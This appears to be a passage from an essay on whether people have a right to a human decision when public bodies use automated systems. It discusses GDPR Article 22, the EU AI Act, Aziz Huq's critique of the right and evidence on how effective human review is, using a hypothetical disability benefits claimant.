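The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as a refusal of disability benefit. A French law of 1978 had already stopped courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of an automatic profile, and a 1995 EU directive required member states to create a right much like the present one. The American law professor Aziz Huq reports in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that neither measure had much practical effect and that there is little record of why European legislators wanted the right.

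Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Decisions that use health data face further restrictions, which have their own exceptions. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The regulation's non-binding preamble includes human review among these safeguards, but the article does not. So a parliament could authorise the benefits system to decide claims, and whether Dina could turn to a human would depend largely on what that law said.

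An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. Europe's data protection authorities have advised that this works only if the employee's involvement is meaningful. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the article because it had not refused the loan itself, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

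This ruling makes it harder to pass off a machine's decision as a human one by having a person sign it. But "drew strongly" is difficult to apply, because even a careful caseworker will agree with a good system nearly every time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a larger package of changes to data law, to let a company rely on Article 22's contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) notes, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

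The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, classes deciding who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. This duty doesn't entitle Dina to have anyone look at her claim. It also doesn't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

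Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment did not postpone this article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

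But they did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much use Dina can make of Article 86 before December 2027. If the office already has its system by then and doesn't change the design significantly, it has until August 2030 to comply with the Act. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Article 86 probably wouldn't cover a simple points formula, though the GDPR still would.

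### Huq's case against the right

Huq considers four kinds of justification for a right to a human decision by the state, and rejects them all. He has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about benefits and bail, rather than most trials. People design and test every machine, so he thinks the right makes sense only as a demand for a human to judge the case after the machine has dealt with it. Its defenders then have to explain why the timing of human involvement matters so much.

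Huq rejects the argument that people need a right to a human decision because humans are more accurate, since machines often make fewer errors at tasks both can do. He adds that even in criminal cases, American courts have not recognised a right to a correct result, only to a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low. If a machine's errors fall mostly on one race, that is a serious problem of equality, but returning to human decisions may produce the same pattern with more errors.

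Perhaps people have an interest in taking part in the decision, whatever the result. Huq looks for this interest in American law and finds little. The right to a defence lawyer, for example, mostly lets defendants choose someone to speak for them. He also doubts that a human hearing is more dignified, since a welfare claimant may have to listen while a powerful stranger discusses her failings. A human can show mercy, but nobody has a right to it. He suspects that the remaining case for a human decision is close to an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

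Huq gives more weight to the claimant's interest in providing information that the machine lacks. A background check wrongly matched Catherine Taylor with a woman facing a drug charge. She also had trouble getting federal housing assistance because of an automated check, until one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems that everyone in her position should have a right to a review by such a person.

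Huq answers that reviewers also introduce errors. Studies found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode risk scores. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines optional in 2005, differences between judges roughly doubled, and a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge might receive six months more. The sentencing example is less convincing, because differences between judges do not show which sentences were wrong. Some judges may have been correcting guidelines that were too severe.

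Even if only people whom the machine has refused can ask for human review, Huq expects that those with bad claims will ask as well as those with good ones, and that wealth and education will affect who asks. He adds that new facts may make no difference if the law fixes in advance which facts count. Reviewing individual cases also leaves officials less time to improve the system for everyone.

The argument about fixed rules does not account for the most common use of an appeal, which is to correct a factual error. Even when a rule lists exactly which facts count, the office can get those facts wrong. Catherine Taylor wanted the housing authority to see that the criminal record belonged to someone else, rather than to consider an unusual fact.

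Another kind of justification concerns how the state reaches its decisions: it might need to have reasons when it acts against someone. Huq points out that the state often gives none, for instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a machine's designers built their reasons into it beforehand. But Dina would learn little from those reasons. Even if the designers were right to count seizures, she still wouldn't know whether the system had based its decision on two a year or two a week.

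Another possible argument is that the state must judge people as individuals and not by statistics. Like Bracanović, Huq accepts statistics in predictions but sees a possible problem when a court establishes what somebody did. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, your laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. You are out and guess that it is blue now, while your friend walks past and sees that it is. Only her evidence depends on what the screen is showing. If courts punished people on evidence like yours, obeying the law would do less to keep anyone out of prison, and punishment would deter fewer crimes. Huq thinks this gives the state a reason to object, but not the accused. That seems wrong, because people who can't avoid punishment by behaving well have lost some control over their lives. But the objection is to a kind of evidence that humans also use, and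 Huq notes that a machine could consider individual evidence too.

The last group of justifications concerns effects on society. Human deciders slow the state down, which could be valuable when it is choosing drone targets. They may guard against too much faith in machines, limit the power of governments and large companies, and allow the law to develop as new cases arise. Huq sympathises with some of these aims but doubts that scattered claimants can achieve them by individually requesting human decisions. Frequent audits, or measures to break up concentrated power, would be more direct.

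Huq would still keep machines away from decisions that require moral judgement, and from those where there is nothing suitable to predict, which critics say is true of teacher evaluation. For other decisions, he proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also comply with due process, privacy and equality norms, though he leaves much of the detail to later work.

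In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq. He thinks that people should be able to demand better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and that they may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. Some claimants now wait years for an official's decision. He also notes that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers entirely by machine, and that customers who have used this service are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But unlike an eBay customer, who can shop elsewhere, a disabled woman who dislikes her state's method can't apply to a different state for her benefit.

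### Replies to Huq

The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in CCR Voices, argues that the right would fit well among existing human rights because it has similar justifications, including due process, equality and political participation. This suggests a reply to Huq, who considers the justifications one at a time and finds that none supports a general right. Several partial justifications might together support a limited one. Freedom of speech helps us find the truth, restrains governments and lets people express themselves, and we keep it even though each of these reasons has exceptions.

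Defenders can also question what Huq would tell Catherine Taylor. He thinks the important question is whether the system as a whole was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about her, and he compares this with criminal trials, where we accept that juries will convict some innocent people. But we let those people appeal even if the court's error rate is low, because an acceptable error rate does not make it acceptable to leave a known error uncorrected. Similarly, if a well-calibrated machine wrongly refuses Dina, the office still owes her 4,000 dollars, and her right to a well-calibrated machine does not help her get it.

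This reply supports a right to contest decisions, but it supports a right to human review only while humans are the best reviewers. A more direct argument for human decisions is that a right to them is easier to enforce. Dina can easily tell whether a person has answered her letter, but she would need statistics and expert help to show that a system is badly calibrated. A simple right may therefore protect people better than a sophisticated one they can't enforce. However, Dina can't tell whether the person who answered has read her file.

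### Whether human review works

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite considerable evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. One explanation is that they expect people to catch the machine's worst mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that this expectation is mostly unfounded. In his view, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would then have a chance to approve or reject the plan.

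Some human reviewers barely examine the cases they decide. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file.

Even careful and independent people may decide wrongly if they trust the machine. CCR Voices cites the British Post Office scandal as a reason to want human decision-makers. Many people who ran local post offices lost their jobs or went to prison because an accounting system called Horizon had faults that its builder and the Post Office concealed. But humans prosecuted and convicted these people. Even with lawyers and a right of appeal, the defendants needed evidence that Horizon made mistakes.

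Other reviewers intervene too much, like the probation officers in Huq's examples. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, however, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cite cases in which human operators did find a machine's errors. They propose that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over her own actions, and the right intentions.

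Australia's assessment delegates have no power to change the level of ongoing home support, and the British judges did not know about Horizon's faults. A caseworker who has read 200 nearly identical files may be unable to concentrate on the next one, which is a failure of self-control in the relevant sense. A caseworker whose manager rewards her for clearing the queue may not want to find mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly helps with power and knowledge, because a designer can provide warnings and a button for overruling the result, but the office has to provide more time and better incentives.

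It may help to send people only the cases where they can add something. Sterz and her colleagues describe systems that produce a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer takes effect automatically; otherwise, a human picks one from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could give any answer.

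### What the principle supports

The principle of conditional agential relevance supports human review where review produces better results or gives people a real chance to contest a decision. Suppose a caseworker reconsiders all 706 claims that the benefits system refuses, of which 18 are valid. If she makes errors at the usual rate, and independently of the system's, she will grant 90 per cent of the valid claims and about 3 per cent of the invalid ones. The results would be roughly:

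| | System alone | With review of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Invalid claims wrongly granted | 12 | 32 |
| All errors | 30 | 34 |

Review increases the number of errors, as Huq would predict. But it gets about 16 more disabled people their money, while adding about 20 wrongful payments. Leaving aside the caseworker's salary, review does more good than harm if a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant, and most people would probably think that it is. Huq's focus on total errors obscures this because it treats all errors alike.

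If the claims that the system gets wrong are also hard for caseworkers, the reviewing caseworker might correct only nine of the 18 wrongful rejections. A wrongful rejection would then have to be about 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment for review to be worthwhile. The case for review is much stronger if people mostly appeal when they have good grounds. If all 18 claimants with valid claims appeal but only 100 of the others do, she will still approve 16 of the valid claims and wrongly pay only about three of the others. Huq is right that people with less money and education may not appeal, so the office should make appealing easy and tell everyone how to do it.

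It would be a mistake for her to review the 294 approvals too. She would stop nearly all of the 12 wrongful payments, but she would also take the benefit away from about 28 people who qualify for it. A right to review avoids this problem, because people don't appeal against decisions in their favour.

So the principle supports a right to have any claim the system refuses reconsidered by a reviewer who can consider new facts and change the result. The office should also have to test its reviewers, for example by adding old claims with known mistakes to their work and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. At present the reviewer would usually be a human. If an independent machine became better at considering what claimants say and finding errors, the principle would no longer require a human, except for claimants like Anna who ask for one when this places little burden on others. The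 principle doesn't support a rule that an official must sign every decision if she merely approves the system's results or makes them worse.

### What dignity would require

Someone who believes that only a person should judge another person would find this right inadequate. By the time Dina gets her review, a machine has already judged her. No human ever judges Carl, whose claim the system granted within a day. Anyone who defends the right on Susienka's grounds would have to demand that a human make the first decision.

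Such a defender should also object to most of the exceptions in Article 22. If we owe people a human decision, we still owe it when a company shows that a machine is necessary for its contracts, or when a parliament authorises the machine. Only the consent exception fits this view, because people can waive what others owe them. The AI Act would help little, since the person who oversees a system under Article 14 may never think about Dina.

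The right would also have to limit how many cases each official decides, or it would guarantee only that a human signs each decision. Caseworkers need 250 hours to decide 1,000 claims at 15 minutes each, but 1,000 hours if proper attention takes an hour per claim. Unless the extra time makes them more accurate, they will still make more errors than the system. According to the OxTalks summary of an Oxford talk, a right to a human decision can be justified, but it may entail considerably more than we expect, and broader principles of justice may often serve its aims better.

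The demand for a human decision is much easier to defend for criminal sentences, because they express condemnation. There are also far fewer sentences than benefits claims to decide, and courts already employ judges. In *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, Farooqui (2026) presents such a right as a way to safeguard fair trials. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury in the United States probably already prevents a machine from deciding whether a defendant is guilty. A legislature could also forbid prison sentences unless a judge has read the case, has the power to choose a different sentence, and explains the chosen one to the offender in person.
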